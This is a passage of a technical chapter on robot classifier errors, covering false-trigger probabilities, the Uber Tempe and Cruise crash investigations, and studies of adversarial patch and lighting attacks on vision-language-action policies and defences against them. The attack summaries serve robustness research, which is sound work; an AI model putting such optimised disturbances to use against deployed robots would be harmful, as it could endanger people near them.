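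A wrong classification can have irreversible results even when the action it triggers can be undone. An operator can reverse a false mode switch, such as those of Lechner's wheeled robot, but cannot undo a collision that happens before the switch is reversed.

A single wrong label is enough to endanger the cup if it occurs while nobody is holding it, whereas the danger for the line-following robot depended on how far a series of errors could push it.

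### The chance of at least one false trigger

Let p be the probability that the classifier wrongly reports a grip in any one frame. If errors are independent, the robot gets through one frame safely with probability 1 − p, and through N frames with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one false trigger is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose p is 0.001, the classifier runs at ten frames a second, and the robot spends ten minutes in total holding out cups that nobody has taken yet. Then N is 10 × 600 = 6,000, and 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.0025, so the chance that the robot drops at least one cup is about 99.8%, even though the classifier is right in 99.9% of these frames. To reduce that chance to 1%, p would have to be about one in 600,000.

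The usual remedy is confirmation, which means acting only after several frames agree. Suppose the robot waits for three "holding" labels in a row. The probability that three given consecutive frames are all wrong is 0.001³, or one in a billion. Ten minutes contains 5,998 such sequences, so the chance of a false trigger in that time is about 5,998 in a billion, or 0.0006%.

That result depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that wrong labels come in runs averaging ten frames, perhaps because a hand passing behind the cup looks like a grip. In a simple model of this, each wrong label has a 90% chance of being followed by another. At the same error rate of 0.001, the robot still gets an average of six wrong labels in 6,000 frames, but they form an average of only 0.6 runs. If the runs start at random, the chance of no runs is e^(−0.6), or 55%, so the chance of at least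 one wrong label is 45%.

A run must last at least three frames to satisfy the confirmation rule. Each run continues to the next frame with probability 0.9, so 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of runs are long enough. The expected number of such runs is 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.486, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.486), or about 38%.

| Pattern of wrong labels | Robot acts on one label | Robot acts on three in a row |
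|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.8% | 0.0006% |
| Runs averaging ten frames | 45% | 38% |

As with the mower at the pond, clustering of errors lowers the risk when a single wrong label is enough to cause the damage. But when the action requires confirmation, the clustered errors are more than 60,000 times as likely as the independent ones to cause a false trigger.

Requiring more agreeing frames also helps against runs of errors, but the robot would need about 40 frames, or four seconds, to reduce the chance of wrongly triggering the action to 1%. A second sensor that fails for different reasons could do better. If a pressure sensor in the gripper wrongly reported a pull during only 1% of the camera's runs of errors, requiring both signals would reduce the chance to at most 0.6%.

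### The price of confirmation

Confirmation also delays the action when the label is right. Waiting for three labels in a row takes at least two extra frames, or a fifth of a second for this robot. The delay is longer if the classifier sometimes misses a real grip, because each miss restarts the count. If it recognises a grip in 90% of frames and its misses are independent, getting three in a row takes 3.7 frames on average, compared with 1.1 for a single label. At 70%, the averages are 6.4 and 1.4 frames, so the person holds the cup for about half a second longer before the robot lets go.

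A looser rule, such as three of the last five frames, reduces the delay because one miss no longer restarts the count. If errors are independent, it raises the chance of a false trigger in ten minutes from 0.0006% to about 0.004%, which is probably acceptable for the shorter delay.

To decide whether confirmation is worthwhile, an engineer can compare what it saves with what it costs. Suppose a "holding" label has just appeared. Let q be the probability that it is right, F the harm from acting on a wrong label, W the harm from waiting when the label is right, and r the share of wrong triggers that confirmation would stop. Confirmation reduces the expected harm if

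(1 − q) · r · F > q · W.

When q is one half and errors are independent, r is almost 1, so confirmation is worthwhile whenever a false trigger does more harm than the delay. In the example with runs, r is only 0.19 for the same q, so confirmation is worthwhile only if a false trigger does more than five times as much harm as the delay.

For the cup, W is tiny because the person only has to wait with a hand on it. The robot is standing still, so it can safely keep holding the cup by default. A moving car has no such default because it keeps driving while it waits. At 70 kilometres an hour, it covers 19 metres in a second, and if the object ahead is a person, the delay may cause an irreversible injury.

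Braking at the first suspicious label can also be dangerous. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, the American road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 into hard braking by the company's driverless taxis, after receiving three reports of rear-end collisions in which the software had braked hard. In a car, both F and W can therefore include a crash, and the engineer has to estimate them for each situation.

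Two well-documented accidents show what can go wrong when a robot delays an action and when it acts right away. In the first, a car delayed braking by a second, and in the second, a car that had stopped started moving again almost immediately.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software labelled the woman and the path it predicted for her.

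| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
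| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its tracking history, the record of where the object had been, and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane typically got the goal of travelling along that lane. An unknown object got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

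Each time the label changed, the software made a new prediction without using the tracking history, which showed something moving across the road. This made the wrong labels more harmful, because each change also removed evidence the software could have used to correct its prediction.

Steadier labels might not have been enough. When the software kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane with the traffic. If it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted a crossing from her speed and direction, but it assigned no standard goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

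A rule that waited for several labels to agree would also have had trouble here, because the labels kept changing. But detecting that something was moving into the car's path was enough to justify braking, and it mattered little whether it was a bicycle or a person. Engineers can therefore speed up confirmation by requiring agreement only on the facts that the action depends on.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour. Avoiding the woman would have required braking beyond Uber's limits, which were a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a cap on how quickly the braking could build up. In such cases, Uber's design called for "action suppression", a one-second period in which the software would not brake. During this second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take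 over. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. Afterwards, avoiding the collision still required braking beyond the limits, so the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. Uber had not designed the software to brake as hard as possible when that would only soften an impact. The car hit the woman at about 63 kilometres an hour.

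A simulation by Volvo, which built the car, suggests that hard braking could still have made a large difference. The car had Volvo's own emergency braking system but switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. In the simulation, Volvo's system started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. The simulation also does not isolate the effect of the one-second delay, because Uber's limits on braking would have applied even without it.

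Uber's delay was reasonable only if the operator was watching the road, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, from six seconds until about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

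The board also named contributing causes. Uber had assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little to prevent them from becoming complacent about the automation. The pedestrian, whose blood contained drugs that can impair perception and judgment, crossed outside a crosswalk. Arizona's transport department did not oversee automated vehicle testing well enough.

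The wrong labels only partly explain the crash, though the board did find that Uber had not adequately managed the risk that its software would fail to classify such a pedestrian and predict her path. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so a weakness of this kind can persist for a long time without causing a fatal crash. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when the label changes. It also allowed the software to use the maximum permitted braking to reduce the force of a collision it could not avoid.

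### The San Francisco collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked too late, hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), submitted to NHTSA that November, describes how the software chose whether the car should pull over or stay where it was after a collision. The choice depended on features such as who else was involved, which part of the car had been hit and how severe the impact seemed. The software wrongly classified this frontal collision as a side collision, so it commanded the car to pull over.

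The engineering consultancy Exponent traced the mistake to object tracking in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. Just before the impact, the front of the car blocked the laser scanners' view of most of the pedestrian's body. They could detect only a raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car. It would have treated any object other than a vehicle in the same way, so Exponent ruled out the unsteady "pedestrian" label as a cause of the second movement. Still, like the classifiers discussed here, the software assigned an event to one of a few categories, each of which triggered a fixed response.

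A map error also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over manoeuvre was supposed to end, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software did not yet register the car as being in an acceptable place to stop. Without the map error, misclassifying the type of collision might have had no effect.

The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second before moving off. It reached about 12 kilometres an hour and stopped 8.8 seconds after first hitting the woman. The software never inferred that she was there, but it detected that one wheel was not turning in step with the others, which triggered a fallback mode that stopped the car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

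Waiting was much the safer choice in this case. A stationary taxi blocks a lane and another vehicle might run into it, but waiting a few more seconds usually does little harm compared with driving over somebody. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a brief wait for their help would have been justified, despite public pressure on robotaxi companies not to obstruct traffic. He would require the software to locate all nearby pedestrians, including any under the car, before moving.

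Counting more frames from the scanners would probably not have corrected the software's error, because they had no clear view of the woman under the car. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the remote staff could see and hear what had happened. As with the pressure sensor in the gripper, the useful check would have come from a source that did not share the original error.

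An extremely rare error can still matter for a large fleet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. The formula used for the cups gives a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such collision in five million miles, and a 63% to almost 100% chance in 100 million miles. Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was.

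The evidence about this case comes largely from Cruise. Exponent worked for the company and relied on its data, and the public version of its report omits many technical details. Koopman recommends assuming that the published reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. But the reports agree on the essential point, even though it reflects badly on the company, that the car moved because its software had misjudged the collision.

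### Measuring how often a robot can recover

Most errors lie somewhere between a broken cup and a wobble that corrects itself. If R is the robot's recoverability, only a share 1 − R of errors leads to failure. For independent errors, the chance of at least one failure becomes

1 − (1 − p(1 − R))ᴺ.

R is the probability that the robot recovers from an error, averaged over the states in which errors actually leave it. With p = 0.001 and N = 6,000 as before, the probability of at least one unrecoverable error falls from 99.8% when R is 0 to 45% when R is 0.9 and 6% when R is 0.99. This assumes that the robot returns to normal after every error it survives.

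*Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) measured recoverability for a vision-language-action policy, a large network that maps camera images and a verbal instruction to robot actions. The policy controlled a simulated robot arm in LIBERO-Long, a set of ten manipulation tasks. The team disturbed the camera images, using a program to optimise the disturbance so that the policy would fail. When the disturbance lasted for the whole run, the success rate fell from 91% to 9%.

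That figure combines two effects. The disturbance makes the policy choose bad actions while it lasts, and those actions leave the arm and objects in a worse state afterwards. To isolate the second effect, the team saved the simulation at chosen moments, removed the disturbance and let the same policy continue with normal images. Recoverability is the share of these runs that succeeded.

The measurement requires each saved state to be an exact copy. The simulator's standard snapshots left out several things, including the gripper's internal command, so the robot could behave differently after a restart for reasons unrelated to the disturbance. The team added the missing information and checked that a restarted run repeated the original actions exactly.

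Any disturbance pushes a robot off course, so a low recovery rate would not by itself show that the optimised one was special. The team therefore compared it with several controls, all of which restarted at the same point in the same task with the same number of steps left:

- In one control, the images were normal, but the team added errors to the robot's actions. These were as large as the errors that the optimised disturbance had caused, but their direction was random and changed from one chunk of actions to the next.
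- Another control used errors of the same size in a random direction that stayed fixed throughout the run, in case persistence was what did the damage.
- A third covered the same part of the image with random content, to test the effect of simply blocking the view.

The policy chose eight actions at a time, which took 0.4 seconds. The team measured the duration of each disturbance from its onset, the point at which it began to change the policy's actions noticeably. The recovery rates on LIBERO-Long were:

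| Disturbance ended | Optimised disturbance | Same-sized errors, fixed direction | Same-sized errors, changing direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At onset | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% |
| One chunk later | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Two chunks later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| Five chunks later | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% |

After five chunks, or two seconds, the robot recovered in 25 of 69 runs with the optimised disturbance, compared with 60 and 62 for the two controls with errors of the same size. It recovered in 95.7% of runs when random content blocked its view, and all runs without a disturbance succeeded. The optimised disturbance lowered recovery by 50.7 percentage points relative to the fixed-direction control (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Results were similar on LIBERO-Goal, a second set of ten tasks, where the robot recovered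 in 39.3% of runs with the optimised disturbance and in 85.4% and 93.3% with the controls.

The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does, even when the error persists in one direction. In the line-following model, an error could push the robot only left or right, so a constant push was the worst possible pattern. An error can push a robot arm in many more directions, and a steady push in a random one may have little effect on the task. The optimised errors presumably pushed the arm in ways that affected the task more, but Wu and colleagues did not identify the mechanism.

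The matching may be imperfect because the team measured error size as an average over all the components of an action. A large error in one important component, such as the gripper command, would count the same as small errors spread over all of them. If the optimised disturbance concentrated its errors in one such component, that could explain part of the gap.

"Unrecoverable" also has a weaker meaning here than for the broken cup. No object left the robot's workspace, and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps. Some of these runs might have succeeded with more time. The experiment therefore measures how hard it was to finish the task in the time left. Measuring irreversible damage would require a different experiment with objects that can break or spill.

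Wu and colleagues also tested how much a late intervention helps. They trained an add-on to the policy to choose better actions while the disturbance continued, then switched it on at set times. On LIBERO-Long, the robot succeeded in 47.4% of runs when the add-on started one chunk after onset, 20.5% when it started five chunks after, and 7.7% without it. On LIBERO-Goal, the same delay of 1.6 seconds reduced success from 88.1% to 39.3%.

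Two other training methods that used disturbed images gave similar results, so the delay mattered much more than the choice between the three methods. A monitor that waited five chunks to confirm a problem would have lost more than half of the successes that were possible after one chunk. The experimenters chose when to intervene, whereas a real robot would first have to detect the problem. They tested each method on only 26 runs for LIBERO-Long and 28 for LIBERO-Goal, although they repeated the training three times.

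A second policy that produces actions differently gave a similar result. After five chunks, its recovery rate was 39.4 percentage points lower with the optimised disturbance than with random content in the same part of the image. But the two policies share most of their network, and all the tests used simulated robots and one type of disturbance.

The disturbance was designed to cause failure, so 36.2% is not an estimate of how often a robot would recover from ordinary mistakes. The rate of nearly 90% in the two controls with random errors may be closer. But ordinary mistakes are not random either, and a policy that consistently misjudges where a cup is will keep reaching for the wrong place. A team could use the same procedure to measure recovery from such mistakes by recording them during normal operation and restarting the robot from the states they led to.

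## Does training against worst-case inputs produce worse kinds of error?

If optimised disturbances can stop a robot arm from finishing its task, an obvious defence is to train the policy on them. Lechner and colleagues argued in 2021 that such training makes a robot worse in ordinary use, and tried to prove that it leads to conditional errors in particular. With newer defences, vision-language-action policies succeed almost as often on normal images as they did before. This seems to contradict Lechner and colleagues, but a success rate doesn't show which errors remain, and at least one defence from 2026 made a robot worse at a specific kind of task.

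### What each kind of training minimises

Ordinary training adjusts a network f to reduce its average loss on n recorded examples:

(1/n) · Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

Adversarial training instead reduces the average of the worst losses near those examples:

(1/n) · Σ max L(yᵢ, f(x̃)), with the maximum over all x̃ within ε of xᵢ.

Finding the true maximum takes too long for an image network, so programs usually settle for a quick approximation.

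Safety-domain training adds a second term to the ordinary objective:

(1/n) · Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · (1/k) · Σ max L(zⱼ, f(x̃)), with the maximum over all x̃ in Dⱼ.

Here D₁ to Dₖ are the safety domains, zⱼ is the safe label for Dⱼ, and λ sets the weight of safety relative to copying the recorded examples. Adversarial training is the special case in which each domain is the neighbourhood of one example and the first term is absent.

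The wheeled robot's rule was that it must never drive forward with an object within 20 centimetres. The first term of the training objective rewards the network for copying the recorded steering labels, and the second penalises it for the scan on which it comes closest to breaking the rule. The network has to give a safe label for every scan in the domain, even though most scans in the stricter domains could never come from a real room.

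The domains also exclude any scan with a ray longer than 3 or 4 metres. If one ray passes through an open door and measures 5 metres, the scan is outside every domain, even if an object is 10 centimetres ahead. The network may still keep the robot from driving forward, but the training no longer guarantees this.

### The theorem on conditional errors

Lechner and colleagues stated a theorem that a safety-trained network's expected loss is no higher inside the domains than outside them. They made four main assumptions:

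- Training continues until the worst loss in any domain is at most a threshold δ.
- The total training loss, which includes both terms of the objective, is at least δ.
- The expected loss on new data is at least as high as the average loss on the training data.
- The domains are bounded, and none of their labels contradicts a recorded example.

Inside a domain, no scan can have a higher loss than the worst one, so the average loss is at most δ. Outside the domains, the expected loss is at least the training loss by the third assumption, and the training loss is at least δ by the second. The network's average loss is therefore at least as high outside the domains as inside.

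The last step of the proof has a gap. The second assumption covers the two terms of the objective together, but the proof needs it to hold for the first term alone. Suppose δ is 0.1, λ is 1, the loss on the recorded examples is 0.05 and the loss on the domains is 0.08. The total of 0.13 satisfies the assumption, but the loss on the examples is below δ, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

One can repair the proof by assuming that the loss on the examples is at least δ, but the theorem then adds little to its assumptions. If the average loss over all data is at least δ and the loss inside the domains is at most δ, the loss outside must be at least δ.

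It is also unclear whether the repaired assumption held for the robot. The steering network with the mildest safety rule labelled 99.7% of its training scans correctly, so its loss on them was probably small. The theorem would cover this network only if its worst loss in any domain was even smaller, and the paper does not report δ.

The theorem also assumes one correct label per domain, while the robot's rule allowed any of the four labels that do not drive it forward. A network that outputs "backward" when the correct label is "stay" satisfies the rule but is still wrong, so a low safety loss does not guarantee a low steering loss inside the domains.

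Even a flawless version would not show that safety-domain training causes conditional errors, because it compares two regions for one network rather than two ways of training. An ordinary network might also do better inside the domains, since a wall right in front of the robot could be an easy case. The difference may also be harmless. If δ is 0.01 and the loss outside the domains is 0.02, the network meets the definition of a conditional error when the threshold is set between those values. With the usual logarithmic loss, it would still typically give the correct label a probability of about 98% outside the domains.

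### Do the extra errors lie near the boundary?

Lechner and colleagues' second claim does compare the two ways of training. They argued that safety-domain training makes a network worse only on inputs that are outside the safety domains but close to one of them. For the robot, this would mean that a network trained never to drive towards an object 20 centimetres away would also not drive when the object is 30 centimetres away, and would get stuck in a narrow hallway.

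The printed inequality appears to be reversed. It puts the extra errors at least K away from every point in the domains, whereas "near the boundary" means less than K away from at least one of them. The same reversal occurs in the proof, which treats nearby points as independent, although the paper assumes this of points that are far apart.

With the signs corrected, the argument starts from the assumptions that training at one input has no effect on inputs farther away than K, and that retraining a network leaves its expected losses about the same. If so, an input farther than K from every domain will have about the same loss whether or not the training includes the domains, so any clear increase in loss must be within K of a domain.

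This depends heavily on the first assumption. All inputs pass through the same parameters, so a change that fixes one scan can affect a very different one. The claim also doesn't specify K, and if K is large enough, every scan in the building is "near" a domain. Contrary to what the paper says, the theorem doesn't rule out extra errors inside the domains, because a loss below δ can still be higher than an ordinary network's loss on the same scan.

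The idea remains a reasonable hypothesis and fits the robot's failures in tight spaces. Someone could test it by comparing the two networks on the same scans and plotting the extra mistakes against the distance to the nearest domain.

### The 2022 follow-up

In their follow-up, Lechner and colleagues trained 456 networks for three tasks to test whether newer methods had removed the drawback of adversarial training. The methods included larger networks, smoother formulas inside the network, different training settings and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The team also tried adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training.

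The first task was to steer a simulated car from camera images. The network predicted the road's curvature rather than a class, but its errors fed back into the next image, as a classifier's would. The team ran each network 100 times in each of four conditions (summer, winter, autumn and night) and counted how often the car left the road. The training data came only from summer and winter.

Most of the ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. None of the networks given strong adversarial training drove safely, even in these familiar conditions, although the large network and the vision transformer did better than the rest. In autumn and at night, no adversarially trained network drove safely, however weak or strong the training. This is some evidence of conditional errors.

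For the gesture task, the team measured accuracy under attack on validation images, with a program that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 256. They measured ordinary accuracy on the 459 new images. The table gives averages over five training runs for some of the networks:

| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 2.3% | 93.5% |
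| ResNet50 | Adversarial, 2 steps | 55.3% | 76.0% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial, 4 steps | 77.0% | 68.6% |
| Small vision transformer | Ordinary | 0.8% | 94.1% |
| Large vision transformer | Ordinary | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| Large vision transformer | Adversarial, 8 steps, with weight perturbation | 89.7% | 88.9% |

ResNet50 shows the usual trade-off, but the large vision transformer does not. The transformer did slightly better on new images with the strongest training than with ordinary training, though the difference could easily be due to chance. With the strongest training, it was about 5 points less accurate than the best ordinarily trained network and 89 points more accurate under attack.

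The third task used the steering network with certified safety rules. Networks with up to 16 times as many parameters were only a few percentage points more accurate. The best average accuracy was 78.7% with the mildest rule and 53.9% with the strictest, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training. With the safety rules, no average reached the 80% that the first robot had seemed to need.

Lechner and colleagues wrote that no safety-trained network exceeded 80%, but this can be true only of the averages. If five runs have a mean of 78.7% and a standard deviation of 3.4 points, at least one must have scored above 80%.

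They concluded that the loss of accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude, but that a combination of methods might eventually close the gap. The driving and steering results support this conclusion much better than the large gesture network's results do. That network's 88.9% accuracy is just under the 90% mark from the first robot, but that mark referred to validation accuracy, and the team treated 80% as acceptable on the new images. Nobody reported running this network on the robot, so its effect on false mode switches is unknown.

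### When the most accurate estimate controls worse

Accuracy on normal data can also be the wrong goal. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) studies a vehicle that estimates its position from camera images. A filter combines each camera reading with a prediction from the vehicle's earlier motion, and engineers choose how much weight to give the camera.

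Suppose the prediction is typically off by 1 metre and the camera by half a metre, and the two errors are independent. The most accurate filter gives the camera a weight of 0.8 and the prediction 0.2. A more cautious filter weights them equally. If rain increases the camera's typical error to 1.5 metres and nobody adjusts the weights, the cautious filter becomes the better one:

| Weight on the camera | Typical error in clear weather | Typical error in rain |
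|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.45 m | 1.22 m |
| 0.5 | 0.56 m | 0.90 m |

Al Makdah and colleagues proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for filters of this type. If a filter is already as insensitive to changes in the noise as its accuracy allows, making it more accurate under the expected noise also makes it more sensitive to those changes. In a simulation, the most accurate filter kept the vehicle closer to its path under the expected noise, but a less accurate filter did better when the noise variance was 25 times as large.

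The theorem is about the filter that follows the learned network, so it does not show that a more accurate network is less robust. It also concerns changes in average noise, while adversarial training prepares for the single worst input. Still, it gives a good reason to accept lower accuracy on recorded data if the robot will meet different conditions. In the driving results, training against altered pixels did not prepare the networks for autumn, so engineers have to choose the right kind of robustness before accepting lower accuracy to get it.

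### Defences of vision-language-action policies

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed only the policy's visual encoder, the part that converts a camera image into numbers for the rest of the network. Their attack places an optimised patch in the image, and their defence minimises the average of

α · ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + (1 − α) · ‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²,

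where v is a normal image, v′ is the same image with a patch, E₀ is the original encoder and E is the new one. The first term keeps the encoder's output for normal images as it was. The second makes the output for a patched image match the original output for the normal image. If both terms reached zero, the policy would act exactly as before, with or without a patch. The team gave the terms equal weight and kept generating new patches during training.

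The defence was tested on OpenVLA, a single-camera policy, in the four LIBERO collections of simulated tasks. Without the defence, the optimised patch made every run fail.

| Collection | Failures without a patch, before defence | Failures without a patch, after defence | Failures with the patch, after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1% | 17.9% | 39.4% |
| Object | 12.0% | 17.3% | 58.6% |
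| Goal | 26.9% | 22.8% | 73.9% |
| Long | 48.1% | 49.0% | 91.2% |

Without a patch, the failure rate rose by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, but it rose by 5.3 points on Object and fell by 4.1 on Goal, so the side effects depended on the task. The defence also lowered the average failure rate with random-noise patches from about 47% to 27%. An owner who doesn't expect an attack might value this more, since a sticker or a dirty lens could disturb a camera in a similar way.

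A year later, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, applied the same defence to a newer version of OpenVLA with two cameras. They ran 500 trials per condition:

| Condition | Goal, before | Goal, after | Long, before | Long, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 97.2% | 96.4% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| Fixed patches on both cameras | 22.2% | 96.2% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
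| Patches optimised again for each policy | 22.2% | 85.4% | 10.0% | 43.8% |

These figures are success rates. Without a disturbance, there were four more failures with the defence in 500 runs on Goal and three more on Long, which could easily be chance. But the data would also fit a true loss of 3 or 4 percentage points, which would roughly double the failure rate on Goal.

The last row is the fairer test of the defence because it lets an attacker respond to it. The success rate on Long then falls by about half. The protection was also narrow. Against a different attack on the original OpenVLA, the defended policies succeeded in only 2.8% of runs on Goal and 1.0% on Long. Another defence, structure-aware robust fine-tuning, raised these rates to 73.0% and 43.2% while barely reducing success in undisturbed runs.

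Zhang and colleagues also found that a defence can transfer between tasks. They recorded how the training changed the encoder's numbers on two collections, then added a combination of those changes to a policy for another collection. When the combination was the right size, it protected the policy and barely changed undisturbed success. Too strong a defence was harmful, as it was with the steering robot's safety rules. When they added the two changes in full, undisturbed success fell from 97.2% to 86.4% on Goal and from 93.2% to 76.8% on Long, and protection was also worse.

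On a physical robot arm, printed patches reduced average success over four tasks from 68.0% to 20.3%, and the original defence raised it to 48.5%. These results show that the defence works outside a simulator, but they do not include undisturbed trials of the defended policies, so they do not show whether it lowers success when no patch is present.

### Why the verdict may have changed

The training covers very different inputs in each case. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of the image, so the policy can learn to ignore it and use the rest. An attack on the gesture network could change every pixel, and the steering rules fixed the network's behaviour over enormous sets of scans. Training against the patch is less demanding, so it probably reduces performance less.

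The defence of vision-language-action policies also starts from a capable encoder and explicitly preserves its output on normal images. The adversarial training that Lechner and colleagues used for the gesture network in 2021 had no such safeguard. It also largely failed to teach the network to resist altered images. The network labelled only 52.0% of the altered training images correctly at 1 step and 32.5% at 2 steps, which is no better than guessing among three labels. The 18 false mode switches may therefore show what happens when adversarial training fails, and a network that had learned to resist the changes might have behaved differently.

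Third, the studies measure errors differently. The policy studies count a run as a success if the arm finishes in the allowed number of steps, so their results omit mistakes that feedback corrects, whereas every false switch counted against the gesture network. A defended policy could therefore make many more small errors than before without lowering its success rate.

The teams also tested undisturbed success on the kinds of task they had trained the policies for. In the driving study, adversarial training did the most damage in unfamiliar conditions. The policies could have suffered a similar loss, which tests on familiar tasks would miss.

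No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. A useful start would be to retrain the gesture network with a term that preserves its output on normal images, then repeat the seven scenarios on the robot.

### Which errors remain

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report whether the remaining errors are transient, conditional or systematic. They report on which collections of tasks success rose or fell, but not which images led to wrong actions or how long the errors lasted.

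The clearest example of a conditional error comes from a defence against changes in lighting. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) attacked the SmolVLA policy with optimised illumination, then trained it to resist the attack. Simple adversarial training made the policy largely ignore colour and rely on shape. It still did well on greyscale images, but in real tasks that depended on colour, it succeeded at most 48.8% of the time with no attack, compared with 78.8% for the undefended policy.

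This is a conditional error in the informative sense, because the affected tasks can be described by their dependence on colour, without referring to the mistakes. An average could easily hide it. If one task in ten depended on colour, a 30-point drop in success on those tasks alone would lower overall success by only 3 points.

The training had taught the policy to treat colour as noise because the attack changed it, although the task sometimes required it. Watanabe and colleagues then developed a version of adversarial training that preserves colour information. Policies trained this way succeeded on the colour-dependent tasks 95.0% of the time without an attack and 88.8% with one. The conditional error therefore came from the original training method, and the new version avoided it.

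*What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) addresses the same problem without worst-case inputs. It trains the policy to ignore changes that leave the task the same, such as a new camera angle, and to respond to changes that alter the task. With camera angles like those in training, the policy succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 71.0% for a standard method. With the camera 28 degrees off, farther than in training, it succeeded 32.9% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the standard method.

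A team can also leave the policy unchanged and add a detector for attacks. The detector in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) raised OpenVLA's success under one attack from 0–7% to 42–73%, depending on the collection. Success without an attack changed by no more than 3 percentage points in 100 runs per collection. Because the policy isn't retrained, it can't learn to ignore colour, but a false alarm can still interrupt a task that was going well.

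## Can the kinds of error be told apart before they do harm?

Each kind of classifier error shows up in a different test, and the usual test, which scores a shuffled set of labelled images, reveals none of them clearly. Watanabe and colleagues, for example, exposed their policy's weakness by testing it on tasks that depended on colour. Software can also monitor the robot for signs of failure while it runs, but an alarm seldom shows which kind of error caused it.

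### What a shuffled test set hides

Suppose a team tests a mower's classifier on 1,000 frames and finds 20 errors, a misclassification rate of 2%. The camera faced a low sun in 40 of the frames, and the team noted which ones. The same 2% could come from two very different classifiers:

| Pattern of errors | Errors in the 40 glare frames | Errors in the other 960 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered (typical result) | 1 (2.5%) | 19 (2.0%) |
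| All in glare | 20 (50%) | 0 |

If the errors were scattered at random, all 20 would fall in the glare frames less than once in 10³⁰ test sets, so splitting the results by condition makes this conditional error obvious. But the split gives only a rough estimate of the error rate in glare, between 34% and 66% at 95% confidence, and the range is wider if all 40 frames come from the same evening.

The split does not show how long the errors last. If the mower drove through the glare in one stretch, the 20 wrong labels could have alternated with correct ones or formed a single run. At the speed and frame rate assumed earlier, the mower travels 2.5 centimetres during each isolated mistake but 50 centimetres during the run. To tell these cases apart, the team has to keep the frames in order and count the consecutive errors in each run.

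To find out whether an error is transient, the team has to test inputs close to the misclassified one. It could make 100 copies of each misclassified frame, shifting each one by a pixel, changing its brightness slightly or adding camera noise. If nearly all the copies get the right label, the error is probably confined to a small region of inputs. If most get the wrong label, the team should look for a condition that the frame shares with other failures.

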